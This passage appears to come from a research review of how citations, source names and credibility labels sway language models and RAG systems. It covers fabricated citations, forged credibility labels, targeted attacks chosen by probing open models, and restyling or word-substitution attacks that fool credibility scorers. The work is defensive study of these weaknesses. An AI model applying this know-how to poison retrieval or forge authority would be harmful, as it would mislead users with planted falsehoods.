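Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, introduced AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts built from 110,282 claims in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They paired both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations, and also presented each claim without a citation. Each citation gave an author, a venue and a year, in one of 40 wordings. The real citations referred to existing publications, but the researchers did not choose them for supporting the claim. Half of all the citations came from a different field than the claim.

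Seven models took the test, three of them on the full set and four on a balanced sample of about 15,000 prompts. Another model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct answer and judged whether each output contained a hallucination, here meaning a factual error. A fabricated citation on a true claim raised the error rate in every model:

| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Rise compared with no citation | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
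|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 points | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 points | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 points | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 points | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 points | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 points | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 points | No clear effect |

Khurana and colleagues call this combination the worst in every model they tested, but in their own baselines two of the seven made more errors with no citation at all. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42.2% of false claims without a citation, compared with 24.1% here, and DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 19.4%.

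When a prompt included a citation supporting the claim, Llama, GPT and Claude made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones. This suggests that the citation made these models more doubtful of whatever claim it accompanied. The researchers interpret the rise in errors on true claims as models denying correct facts under the pressure of authority, but a model that deferred to the citation would accept those claims and make fewer errors.

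Other results fit this explanation. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. In GPT 5.4 mini, the increase was 15.6 points, about four fifths of the increase from fabricated citations, so most of the effect did not depend on the citation being fabricated. A poor match between claim and citation could also make a model less likely to accept the claim. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with a legal citation and on 35.7% of those with a citation from another field.

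The judge may also account for some of the rise. It could not look up references, and if an output accepted a true claim but repeated the invented reference as genuine, the judge might reasonably mark that as a hallucination. Two researchers annotated 1,500 outputs as a check and agreed with each other on 90.7% of them, but this agreement does not show whether an error concerned the fact or the reference.

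Fabricated citations on false claims, the case a forger would care most about, increased errors only slightly in the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, by at most 4.6 points. They reduced errors by between 6.5 and 13.9 points in Llama, GPT and Claude. According to Khurana and colleagues, an earlier test set called FalseCite (Mao and colleagues, 2025) paired false claims with invented citations in 82,000 prompts, and the citations consistently increased errors in the three models tested. That result did not hold for all seven models in the newer study.

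The wording of the citation mattered more than the journal. Opening with "According to" and the source, which an attacker can easily do in planted text, was the riskiest or second-riskiest format in five of the seven models. Giving only a name and a year was the safest in six.

The prestige of the venue cited for an invented article had almost no effect on the models' error rates. The researchers sorted 480 venues into four tiers, mostly by published journal rankings. Within each model, error rates differed between tiers by only 0.5 to 3.7 points, and they did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model.

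These results apply only partly to RAG. Each prompt contained one claim and no retrieved passage, so the model had no evidence to read and no second source to compare. The general-knowledge results need particular caution. Claims in that domain had no academic references, so the researchers filled in "real" citations from science, law and medicine. A journal reference attached to an encyclopedia fact looks odd whether or not the article exists, so comparing real with fabricated citations means little there. That domain also had the highest error rates, up to 77.9% for true claims with a fabricated citation.

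### Authority against what the model already holds

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues varied the stated source of misleading texts. They again used questions that a model had answered correctly in every attempt. Some texts took true statements about the right answer and replaced its name with that of a plausible wrong answer. Others gave accurate but irrelevant information about the wrong answer. The researchers credited the texts to sources of low credibility (such as friends), medium credibility (blogs) or high credibility (academic papers and well-known news outlets). The models' answers were less accurate when the source had medium or high credibility than when it had low credibility.

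Qwen2.5 32B lost more accuracy on facts it knew only in isolation, which the researchers identified by asking it roughly eight related questions per fact. Its accuracy started at almost 100% whether it had done well or badly on the related questions. After one misleading text with a source, accuracy fell to 87.2% for facts where it had done well and 79.2% for those where it had done badly. The latter group contained more obscure facts.

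Step-by-step reasoning gave no reliable protection. With a misleading text present, a Qwen3 model without built-in reasoning answered 85.4% of the better-connected questions correctly when it replied directly, but only 66.1% when it reasoned first. Asking it to reconsider its first reply raised accuracy to 90.2%. Reconsideration helped in nearly all the tests, and an operator can add this step with few extra resources.

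Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested opinions on 12 health claims in four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o. Each model rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale and then wrote a counter-claim to its own position. The researchers returned the counter-claim with a source and a description of the evidence. The source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization, or WHO (level 4), and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. They measured the response with a quantity they call trust elasticity:

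TE(a, e) = d · (s_1 − s_0) / (a · e)

The ratings before and after are s_0 and s_1, and the levels of authority and evidence are a and e. The factor d is +1 or −1, whichever makes a move towards the counter-claim positive.

On four clearly false claims, such as that childhood vaccines cause autism, average elasticity was between 0.02 and 0.26. The researchers describe this as immunity, but a low value is poor evidence that a forged WHO statement has no effect, because the formula divides the model's shift by the strength of the attempt. For a randomised trial reported by the WHO, that strength (a · e) is 16, so a model that moved the full six points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would have an elasticity of only 0.375.

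The raw shifts in the appendix show that ratings of the clearly false claims moved further towards the falsehood as the authority of the forged source increased. At the WHO level, the average shift was one to two points in all four models. For Qwen, this is hard to reconcile with another table, in which its ratings of two of the four claims never moved under any combination. A two-point shift takes a model from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", so the forged attribution made the rejection less firm but did not turn it into agreement.

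Models yielded more on exaggerated or absolute claims, such as the claim that walking more than 7,500 steps a day has no further benefit. Qi and Lerman's main text describes these shifts as persuasion, but the appendix describes many of them as models hardening their position. The formula supports the persuasion reading, because a model that first agrees and then moves down the scale has moved towards the counter-claim, and most of the elasticities are positive.

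The WHO's name influenced some models more than others. The researchers compared the two higher levels of authority with the two lower ones when the evidence was weak. In GPT-4o, the higher authority produced the larger shift in at least three quarters of the comparisons for 10 of the 12 claims, but in Llama this was true for only one claim. Some of the difference may come from the counter-claims, which each model wrote for itself and which may have varied in persuasiveness.

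### Choosing between real publishers

Real source names bring in what a model has learned about particular publishers, whereas invented names show how it treats a type of source. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or product offers with the same content but different source names, and asked which was better. A model that judged only content would choose each source about half the time. The larger models clearly preferred some sources, while the smallest came close to choosing evenly.

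In this study, the effect of a journal's name depended on the paper's subject. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. A forger who attaches a famous medical journal's name to a story about physics may therefore gain little. Models also consistently favoured venues with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a venue's recent papers.

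The researchers also swapped labels on real news. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably altered which articles the larger models selected. An instruction not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. In a separate shopping task, a specific instruction to look for low prices raised GPT-4.1 Nano's choice of the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. It seems easier to get a model to follow a given criterion than to get it to ignore a source's name.

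Models usually treated an outlet's name, web address and social media handle alike if they looked similar, which Khan and colleagues think impersonators could exploit. But GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. An impostor using the full name could therefore have an advantage over the real organisation posting under its handle.

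In these tasks, the models judged which item was better, not which was true. The prompts also mentioned journalistic standards or the quality of papers, which invited the models to consider reputation. The percentages therefore don't measure how often models believe forged facts.

The speaker's role can influence a model, as can the publisher. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, studied RAG systems in which the user's statements conflict with the retrieved documents. According to Schuster and colleagues' summary, the models favoured the user. Schuster and colleagues ran a similar test, crediting one table to "User" and the other to "AI Assistant". Larger models tended to choose the user's table and smaller ones the assistant's, except that Gemma models of every size chose the user's. If this holds in practice, a forged document gains further influence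 when a user pastes it into the conversation as their own information.

Some source labels have almost no effect on models. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to rate the logic of news comments. The comments were either unlabelled or labelled as written by a human, an AI or both together. People rated fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 with a human label and 2.40 with no label, while the models' ratings hardly varied. The task is a likelier explanation for the models' results than a general improvement in models, although these three are newer than most of those in the other studies. A reader can find a fallacy in the comment itself, so the author's identity adds little, whereas nothing in two tables with different birth dates shows which is correct.

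### Why source type mattered and journal prestige did not

Source type made a consistent difference in Schuster and colleagues' tests, but journal prestige made almost none in AuthorityBench. The studies differ in several ways, any of which could explain the different results.

AuthorityBench never set one journal against another. A name may have little influence on how a model judges a single claim but still determine which of two conflicting claims it chooses. Khan and colleagues found that models preferred some journals to others, which supports this explanation because their models always compared two items. But they asked the models about quality, which may have produced some of the effect.

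AuthorityBench also covered a narrower range of sources. Every tier consisted of publication venues, and even a low-ranked journal is more formal than an anonymous social media account. A model might distinguish a registry from an anonymous account but treat all journals as roughly equal. The journal preferences that Khan and colleagues found are evidence against this, at least for well-known venues.

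The models' prior knowledge may matter too. Schuster and colleagues used fictional entities, so the models had little except the source to judge by, whereas AuthorityBench used real facts that the models often knew. Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since Xu and colleagues found an effect of authority even for facts their models knew well.

Prestige might have had an effect that doesn't show up in the error rate. If an elite journal made a model 10 points more likely to accept any claim, errors would rise by 10 points on false claims and fall by 10 on true ones. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the average would not change. The rates that Khurana and colleagues report for each tier appear to combine true and false claims, so such an effect remains possible.

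Each explanation predicts a different result in a suitable test:

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Names act as tiebreakers | Show a claim under an elite or an obscure journal, first alone and then against a contradicting passage | Prestige matters only when there is a contradiction |
| Journals are too similar | Add agencies and social media accounts to the single-claim prompts | Source type matters, but journal rank does not |
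| Known facts resist names | Mix invented facts with well-known ones | Prestige matters mainly for invented facts |
| Opposite effects cancel out | Count how often the model accepts true and false claims, separately | Acceptance rises with prestige for both |

The tiebreaker explanation fits the existing results best, and it would matter most for RAG, where retrieved passages often disagree. The cancellation test is the easiest to run, since it needs only a separate count of the answers to prompts that already exist. It should be run first, because if the effects cancel, there is no difference between the two studies to explain.

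## Whether credibility-aware models are easier to mislead

One fabricated passage, even without a credibility label, is often enough to mislead an ordinary RAG model. A forged label therefore does extra harm only if a credibility-aware model errs more often than an ordinary one on the same passages. Nobody appears to have measured this directly. The available evidence comes from RAG systems with unintentionally wrong labels and from quiz questions in which researchers attached a high rating to a wrong answer.

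### The missing measurement

A fair test would keep the questions, passages and base model fixed, and change only whether the model uses credibility labels. The credibility-aware version would need three runs: one with correct labels, one with noisy labels from an ordinary credibility scorer, and one with inverted labels, which rate the false passage highest and the true passages lowest. The ordinary model would need only one run because it never receives the labels.

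Deng and colleagues supply most of this for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, with four Wikipedia passages and one fabricated passage per question:

| Labels | Ordinary RAG | CrAM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36.8% | 64.4% |
| Noisy (GPT-3.5 scores) | 36.8% | 62.2% |
| Inverted | 36.8% | Not tested |

No published experiment seems to fill the last cell for CrAM or any other credibility-aware RAG model, although one may exist. Pan and colleagues also test only correct and noisy labels, as does *ReliableRAG*. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave all their planted documents low-rated source types, and they write that documents with an unknown or misrepresented type would be a harder and more realistic test.

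Fine-tuned models such as CAG need one more control, since training changes a model even without labels. Pan and colleagues partly provide it by training LLaMA-2-7B on the same material with the labels removed and the original answers restored. On the multi-document questions of MuSiQue, the untrained model scored 0.160, the control 0.270 and CAG-7B 0.340, so ordinary fine-tuning could account for 0.110 of the 0.180 gain. On 2WikiMHQA, the control scored 0.245, below the untrained model's 0.312, while CAG-7B scored 0.578. The control also lacked the explanations that CAG learned to write, so the difference between CAG-7B and the control reflects the combined effect of labels and explanations.

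### What honest errors cost

Noisy labels cost these systems accuracy, but in most tests they still did better than ordinary RAG.

In 2024, Pan and colleagues replaced their retriever's credibility labels with perfect ones, and CAG-7B gained 14.4 points on average over three question sets. The gain was 28.6 points on MuSiQue, 13.6 on 2WikiMHQA and only 0.9 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. The 13-billion-parameter version gained 10.3 points on average. Most of the passages that the perfect labels marked as low were irrelevant rather than false, so the experiment measures how much performance drops when labels favour irrelevant text, which is a milder error than labelling a false passage as credible.

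The experiments on credibility-aware generation (CAG) included false passages, but only with correct labels. In a four-option news quiz where 75% of the retrieved articles were fabricated, Mistral 7B scored 0.204 without labels, and the version trained for CAG scored 0.613 with them. The trained model still missed almost two questions in five, even though every fabrication was marked as low credibility.

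Deng and colleagues, also in 2024, compared perfect credibility scores with those from GPT-3.5, a decent but fallible scorer (AUC 0.801). The last column below shows how much of CrAM's gain over ordinary RAG remained with GPT-3.5's scores.

| Base model and questions | Ordinary RAG | CrAM, GPT-3.5 scores | CrAM, perfect scores | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B, Natural Questions | 10.5% | 23.1% | 29.1% | 68% |
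| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 11.9% | 25.1% | 33.6% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 16.0% | 30.7% | 36.9% | 70% |
| Qwen1.5 7B, TriviaQA | 25.0% | 52.1% | 52.9% | 97% |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 28.0% | 56.2% | 59.9% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 36.8% | 62.2% | 64.4% | 92% |

The scorer's mistakes did far more damage on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, than on the trivia questions. GPT-3.5 may have known more of the trivia facts, but this is a guess, because Deng and colleagues report a single AUC for the scorer rather than one for each dataset.

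Their fabricated passages also accidentally helped CrAM somewhat, because many of them named the right answer in order to deny it, along the lines of "not Roentgen, but Einstein". When the researchers blanked out the right answers, CrAM's results with perfect credibility scores fell from 33.6% to 29.9% for Llama 2 13B on Natural Questions, and from 64.4% to 63.7% for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, but CrAM kept most of its lead over ordinary RAG.

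*ReliableRAG*, from August 2026, repeats the comparison on questions that need several documents, with a newer scorer (GLM-4-Flash) and one fabricated document per question. Its own method comes in two versions. One gives the model the selected facts as short strings, and the other gives it the documents those facts came from. For Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, ordinary RAG answered 19.3% correctly, and the credibility-aware methods did as follows:

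| Method | Perfect scores | Scorer-made scores | Drop | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores written in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% | 9.9 points | 66% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% | 17.4 points | 45% |
| Selected facts | 53.4% | 40.3% | 13.1 points | 62% |
| Documents behind the selected facts | 55.1% | 32.3% | 22.8 points | 36% |

The method that performed best with perfect scores performed worst with noisy ones. Putting scores in the prompt helped least when the scores were perfect, but its performance also fell least when they were noisy. Across three base models and three question sets, CrAM and prompt scores always outperformed ordinary RAG, though once by only 2 points. CAG's results in this comparison mean little because it writes long explanations, and the main measure counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected words exactly.

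Better scorers should reduce this loss. In a version of ReliableRAG without the step-by-step reasoning, replacing GLM-4-Flash with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%. But scoring smaller units does not always help, since GLM-4-Flash had an AUC of 0.86 on whole documents and 0.67 on single facts.

Hwang and colleagues found that weighted voting tolerated errors in estimated source weights well. On Natural Questions, its accuracy with estimated weights was always within 1.2 points of its accuracy with the true ones. The weights mattered mainly when bad sources were common. With one unreliable source, weighted voting scored 0.738 and a plain majority vote scored 0.744, but with seven, weighted voting scored 0.552 and the majority vote 0.312. For an operator who faces only a few bad sources, the weights therefore bring little benefit to offset the risk of forgery.

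None of these results can be extrapolated to forged labels. An AUC of 1 means perfect scoring, 0.5 means chance and 0 means fully inverted labels. The scorers above have AUCs between 0.67 and 0.86, so all of them rated true text above false text more often than not. If a straight line is drawn through CrAM's two results for Llama 2 13B on Natural Questions, its lead vanishes at an AUC of about 0.49, close to chance, but the same extrapolation for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA leaves CrAM well ahead even at an AUC of 0. That is implausible, because CrAM would then be removing the true passages from the attention heads that matter most.

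### A high rating on a wrong answer

The nearest test of a forged label uses multiple-choice questions without any retrieved passages. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave 5,000 questions in English and four Indian languages to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B. They asked each question plainly, then again with a sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X". X was a wrong option that stayed the same for a given question. They then counted how often each model switched to X on the questions it had first answered correctly.

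| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma used the ratings much as a label designer would want, rejecting the low-rated source and often following the high-rated one. This made it the easiest of the four models to mislead with a false 90% rating. GPT-5.4 hardly reacted to the rating and rarely switched answers. Qwen hardly reacted to it either, but abandoned more than a quarter of its correct answers whatever the rating, so a model can ignore a credibility label and still adopt the claim attached to it.

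Switching was sometimes reasonable. A source that is right 90% of the time is good evidence for a model that is unsure, and these models answered only 43% to 59% of the plain questions correctly. Ravikiran and Vohra make the same point and avoid calling the switches errors of trust. They required a one-letter answer and turned off extended reasoning where they could, which may have made the models more likely to switch than in normal use.

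The 90% source was never right in these runs, so the table shows only the harm from following ratings. Ravikiran and Vohra tested two other sources with both right and wrong options. Crediting the right option to "a subject expert" instead of "most people who saw this question" raised accuracy across all four models by 11.1 points, from 73.8% to 84.9%. Making the same change for the wrong option lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, from 44.6% to 30.0%.

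### Why the gain and the loss go together

A simple calculation shows why a label that helps a lot when correct can hurt a lot when forged. It uses a pattern from *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, in which Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) studied three small reasoning models (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B). They added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions, and sampled each of 800 combinations of question and suggested answer at least 200 times per model. On average, the hint raised the log-odds of X, ln(p / (1 − p)), by roughly the same amount for any starting probability p between 10% and 90%. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

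Suppose credibility labels work the same way. If the label favours the true answer, it multiplies the odds of that answer by k, and if someone has forged it to favour the false one, it divides them by k. For a question that the model would answer correctly 70% of the time without labels, the results are:

| Weight the model gives the label | Correct label | Forged label |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 1) | 70% | 70% |
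| Moderate (k = 3) | 87.5% | 43.8% |
| Strong (k = 9) | 95.5% | 20.6% |

With strong weight, a correct label adds 25 points and a forged one removes 49. On a hard question where the model starts at 40%, the same weight adds 46 points if the label is correct and removes 33 if it is forged. Ordinary RAG scored below 40% in the CrAM experiments, so accuracy had more room to rise with correct labels than to fall with forged ones.

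Some models make little use of credibility labels in their prompts. In 2024, writing perfect credibility scores into the prompt raised Qwen1.5 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA only from 25.0% to 27.4%, while CrAM raised it to 52.9% with the same scores. Pan and colleagues found that even ChatGPT responded only weakly to labels in its prompt. Since these models gained little from correct labels, they would presumably have lost little to forged ones, although neither team tested this.

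Models can also respond strongly to labels in the prompt. *ReliableRAG* (2026) reports that putting perfect credibility scores in the prompt raised Llama 3 8B from 19.3% to 48.4% on HotpotQA, and Mistral 7B from 18.5% to 45.1%. When Pan and colleagues put labels in the prompt, a Mistral 7B model fell slightly on their HotpotQA questions, from 0.288 to 0.274. Their labels came from a retriever and graded relevance, whereas those in *ReliableRAG* identified a fabricated document without error. Part of the weakness seen in 2024 was probably due to the labels rather than the models. An operator who adds labels to a prompt today should expect the model to follow both accurate and forged labels.

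Low ratings seem to be weaker than they ought to be. Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source of a hint was. If a source picks the right option out of four with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

3r / (1 − r)

At r = 25% the factor is 1, so the hint carries no information and the model should ignore it. At r = 0 the factor is 0, and the model should rule the suggested answer out. Both models instead moved towards the suggested answer both times. They could handle a plain negative, since the hint "the answer is not (X)" did move them away from X. A warning not to trust a quoted excerpt reduced the excerpt's influence but didn't eliminate it.

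Larger models have had the same trouble. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models wrote summaries from a reliable source, such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or the *New York Times*, and a Reddit post that they were told to ignore. A grading model judged that the post had influenced 57% to 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3. All four were widely used at the time, though current models may do better.

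This failing limits what correct labels can achieve, because a passage marked "low" keeps some of its influence. It might also weaken the effect of a forgery. If an intruder marks down the Röntgen passages, they will still influence a model that reads all five passages towards the true answer. CrAM and removal offer less of this accidental protection, since they suppress low-rated text by calculation instead of relying on the model to discount it.

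### How many forgeries cancel the benefit

The missing cell in the first table can at least be bounded. Let A be a credibility-aware model's accuracy with correct labels, F its accuracy with forged ones, and O the accuracy of ordinary RAG. If a share q of the questions carries forged labels, the credibility-aware model averages (1 − q)A + qF. This equals O when

q = (A − O) / (A − F)

For CrAM with Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, A is 64.4 and O is 36.8. In the worst case, every forged label produces a wrong answer, so F is 0 and q = 27.6 / 64.4, or about 43%. CrAM would then stay ahead on average until forgers reach that share of the questions.

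The figure moves with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| Perfect scores, no correct answers under forgery | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 scores where nobody has forged anything (A = 62.2) | 41% |
| Right answers blanked out of the fabricated passages (A = 63.7, O = 38.7) | 39% |
| Model still answers 20% correctly under forgery (F = 20) | 62% |
| Comparison with the same model without any passages (O = 55.7) | 14% |

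The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because CrAM leaves many attention heads unchanged and the model can answer some questions from memory. But the last row shows that ordinary RAG with a fabricated passage is an easy baseline to beat. Llama 3 8B answered 55.7% of the questions from memory, so forgeries on one question in seven would make CrAM worse than no retrieval. CrAM would compare better on recent or obscure facts, where memory is less useful.

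The 43% figure is also based on an experiment in which every question came with a fabricated passage. In a real collection, most questions would not. CrAM gains 27.6 points over ordinary RAG on questions with a correctly labelled false passage and loses up to 36.8 on questions with a forged label. If the two do equally well on questions without a fabricated passage, which Deng and colleagues did not check, then at the largest loss CrAM does worse overall once there are more than three forgeries for every four correctly labelled false passages.

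If 100 out of 10,000 questions have a false passage with a correct low label, another 75 with a forged label would cancel the benefit. Those 75 are 43% of the questions that have a false passage, but only 0.75% of all questions. An operator who reads the break-even point as 43% of traffic would badly overestimate how many forgeries it takes to cancel the benefit.

### The question an attacker has chosen

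Average accuracy measures how well a model does on a randomly chosen question, but an attacker can choose which question to target. If an attacker forges the labels for one question in a test set of 1,000, CrAM's average accuracy falls by at most 0.1 points, far too little for an operator to notice. CrAM would still be more than 27 points ahead of ordinary RAG on average, even though its accuracy on the targeted question could fall to zero.

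For a targeted question, the risk depends on whether the attacker can influence the passage labels. If the attacker publishes a false passage and it correctly gets a low label, CrAM is much harder to mislead than ordinary RAG. In the experiment, ordinary RAG answered wrongly 63.2% of the time and CrAM 35.6%, which is about the error rate of ordinary RAG with no false passage. If the attacker can also forge the label, ordinary RAG's error rate stays at 63.2%, while CrAM's could rise to 100%.

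The extra damage occurs on questions that an ordinary model would get right despite the false passage. The Nobel question is plausibly one of these, since four passages name Röntgen and one names Einstein. If the false passage would mislead an ordinary model anyway, the attacker doesn't need to forge a label.

An attacker might also be able to find a model's weak spots before forging a label. Guo and colleagues found that a hint's effect depended heavily on the question and on the answer the hint suggested, and that this pattern was similar across sources. The shifts caused by "my friend" and "my dog", for example, correlated at 0.78 to 0.89. If labels in RAG behave similarly, an attacker with a copy of an open model could use any source name to find the questions on which the model is most easily swayed.

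Targeted questions may matter more than ordinary ones, and the break-even formula can reflect this if q is the share of potential harm rather than the share of questions. Suppose forged labels affect 1% of questions, but those questions carry half of the potential harm from wrong answers. Then q is 50%, and CrAM is worse than ordinary RAG in the worst case, even though its average accuracy still looks excellent.

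### Training on wrong labels

One reply is that models rely too much on credibility labels because their training never penalised them for it. If developers deliberately put wrong labels in the training data, the model would learn to rely on labels somewhat less. No published work seems to have tested this for credibility labels, so the only support for it is argument.

Random errors would mostly teach the model how much to trust labels overall. Suppose developers invert a share ε of the training labels, and each label simply favours one of two answers. The model that predicts best multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

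k = (1 − ε) / ε

k is 9 when a tenth of the labels are wrong, 3 when a quarter are wrong, and 1 when half are wrong. These are the three weights in the earlier table, so adding errors moves the model up that table. It then loses less to a forged label and gains less from a correct one. A developer could get the same effect more easily by setting CrAM to suppress less.

A model trained with 10% wrong labels also learns that a "high" label is right 90% of the time. But the label is always wrong on the question an attacker has picked, and that training would not have prepared the model for this.

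CAG partly tests whether credibility-aware models are easier to mislead. It learned from its retriever's imperfect labels, but it still performed much better when given perfect labels at test time, so its answers depended heavily on the labels it received.

Training could achieve more if something besides the label suggested that the label was wrong. For example, developers could write training examples in which one highly rated passage contradicts four lower-rated ones that agree, and the explanation supports the four. The model might then learn to follow labels in general but doubt a high rating on a passage that all the others contradict. This would improve on the trade-off because the model would be using information from outside the label. But it wouldn't help against an attacker who plants several agreeing passages, and it could teach the model to reject a genuine expert who disagrees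 with four poor websites.

A useful experiment would train three copies of one model with 0%, 10% and 25% of the labels inverted, and a fourth copy on the contradiction examples. It would then test all four with both correct and inverted labels. The fourth copy would be an improvement if inverted labels hurt its performance less than that of a copy that gained equally from correct labels. The test should include kinds of forgery absent from training, since a forger can avoid those used in training.

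### Coarser labels

A second response is to use fewer credibility levels. Pan and colleagues tested four untrained models on four question sets with ten levels instead of three, and accuracy fell in 12 of the 16 cases. Some exceptions were large, and LLaMA-2-7B gained 8.8 points on 2WikiMHQA. All of the labels came from a retriever, so the experiment supports coarse labels as a remedy for unintentional imprecision but doesn't show whether they help against forgery.

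A coarse rating scale reduces the effect of small errors, but an intruder who can edit a rating can change "low" to "high" as easily as 3 to 10.

Coarse labels do help against forgery in one situation, when the honest passages already have the top label and the forger can only tie with them. With five "high" labels on the Nobel question, a sensibly written system falls back to ordinary RAG. On a ten-point scale, the forger could have outscored honest 8s with a 10.

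The tie protects only questions that highly rated sources have covered. If the four Röntgen passages came from small websites with a "low" or "medium" label, a passage with a forged "high" label would outrank them all.

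## Imitating authoritative style to fool credibility scorers

A forger who cannot edit a system's metadata can still get a high credibility label by writing text that a scorer rewards. Studies from 2023 and 2024 misled scorers with restyled articles and small word changes, though those scorers are now old. A 2026 experiment found a related weakness in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which often trusted a source more when it quoted impossible statistics.

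### What a scorer learns

A trained classifier gives a passage a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unreliable, and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. A prompted language model is instructed to rate the passage and writes a rating, as GPT-3.5 did for CrAM. Both kinds of scorer can rate a passage without looking anything up.

A classifier's training labels often describe the publisher rather than the article. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion trained classifiers on 60,235 news articles. Journalists had judged how partisan each outlet was overall, and every article took its outlet's label. Articles from partisan outlets therefore counted as non-credible and those from balanced outlets as credible, whether or not they were true. A classifier with no access to outside facts can best reproduce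 such labels by recognising how each kind of outlet writes.

A sober tone, references and exact figures are reasonable signs of reliability when they come from real reporting. But a forger can add them without doing any reporting, as with the dateline and archive reference on the Einstein story.

### False news in a reputable style

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) tested 13 fake-news detectors on articles restyled by GPT-3.5, which rewrote false articles in the style of CNN and true ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. They measured performance with the F1 score, averaged over the true and false classes. For fake articles, F1 combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Guessing would score about 50 on these evenly split test sets.

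| Detector | PolitiFact (politics), original → restyled | GossipCop (celebrities), original → restyled | LUN (unreliable news), original → restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

The largest fall was 38.3 points, for Llama 2 on LUN. Several of the scores on restyled text are well below 50, so style was leading those detectors towards the wrong answer. The detectors trained for the task lost less than six points on celebrity gossip, perhaps because true and false gossip already sound much alike.

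These figures probably overstate what a forger could achieve by restyling alone. A forger would disguise only false articles, but the test also rewrote true ones to sound like a tabloid. Some of the drop in scores must come from detectors rejecting those true articles, and the published scores do not separate these errors from the false articles that detectors accepted.

### Small edits

Przybyła and colleagues also built BODEGA, a benchmark that measures how easily small changes to a text can reverse a classifier's decision. It covers partisan news, propaganda in single sentences, claims paired with evidence, and rumours on Twitter. They ran eight attack methods against four classifiers, the newest based on Google's Gemma models from early 2024. One method, BERT-ATTACK, replaces words with alternatives suggested by a language model and watches how the score changes. Averaged over the four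 classifiers, it did as follows:

| Task | Decisions reversed | Queries to the classifier per text |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 90% | 910 |
| Propaganda | 72% | 76 |
| Claims with evidence | 83% | 153 |
| Rumours | 62% | 860 |

Small changes could reverse a classifier's decision. Replacing "Despite" with "Given" at the start of one propaganda sentence moved a classifier from 95% confidence that the sentence was propaganda to 55% confidence that it was not. But these results count reversals in both directions, and a forger benefits only when unreliable text passes as reliable.

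Larger classifiers were usually more accurate on ordinary text but not reliably harder to fool. On claims with evidence, the best attack on the larger Gemma model scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT, a much smaller model from 2018. But on partisan news, the larger Gemma model was the hardest of the four classifiers to fool. An operator therefore can't use a scorer's size or its accuracy on ordinary text to predict how hard it is to fool.

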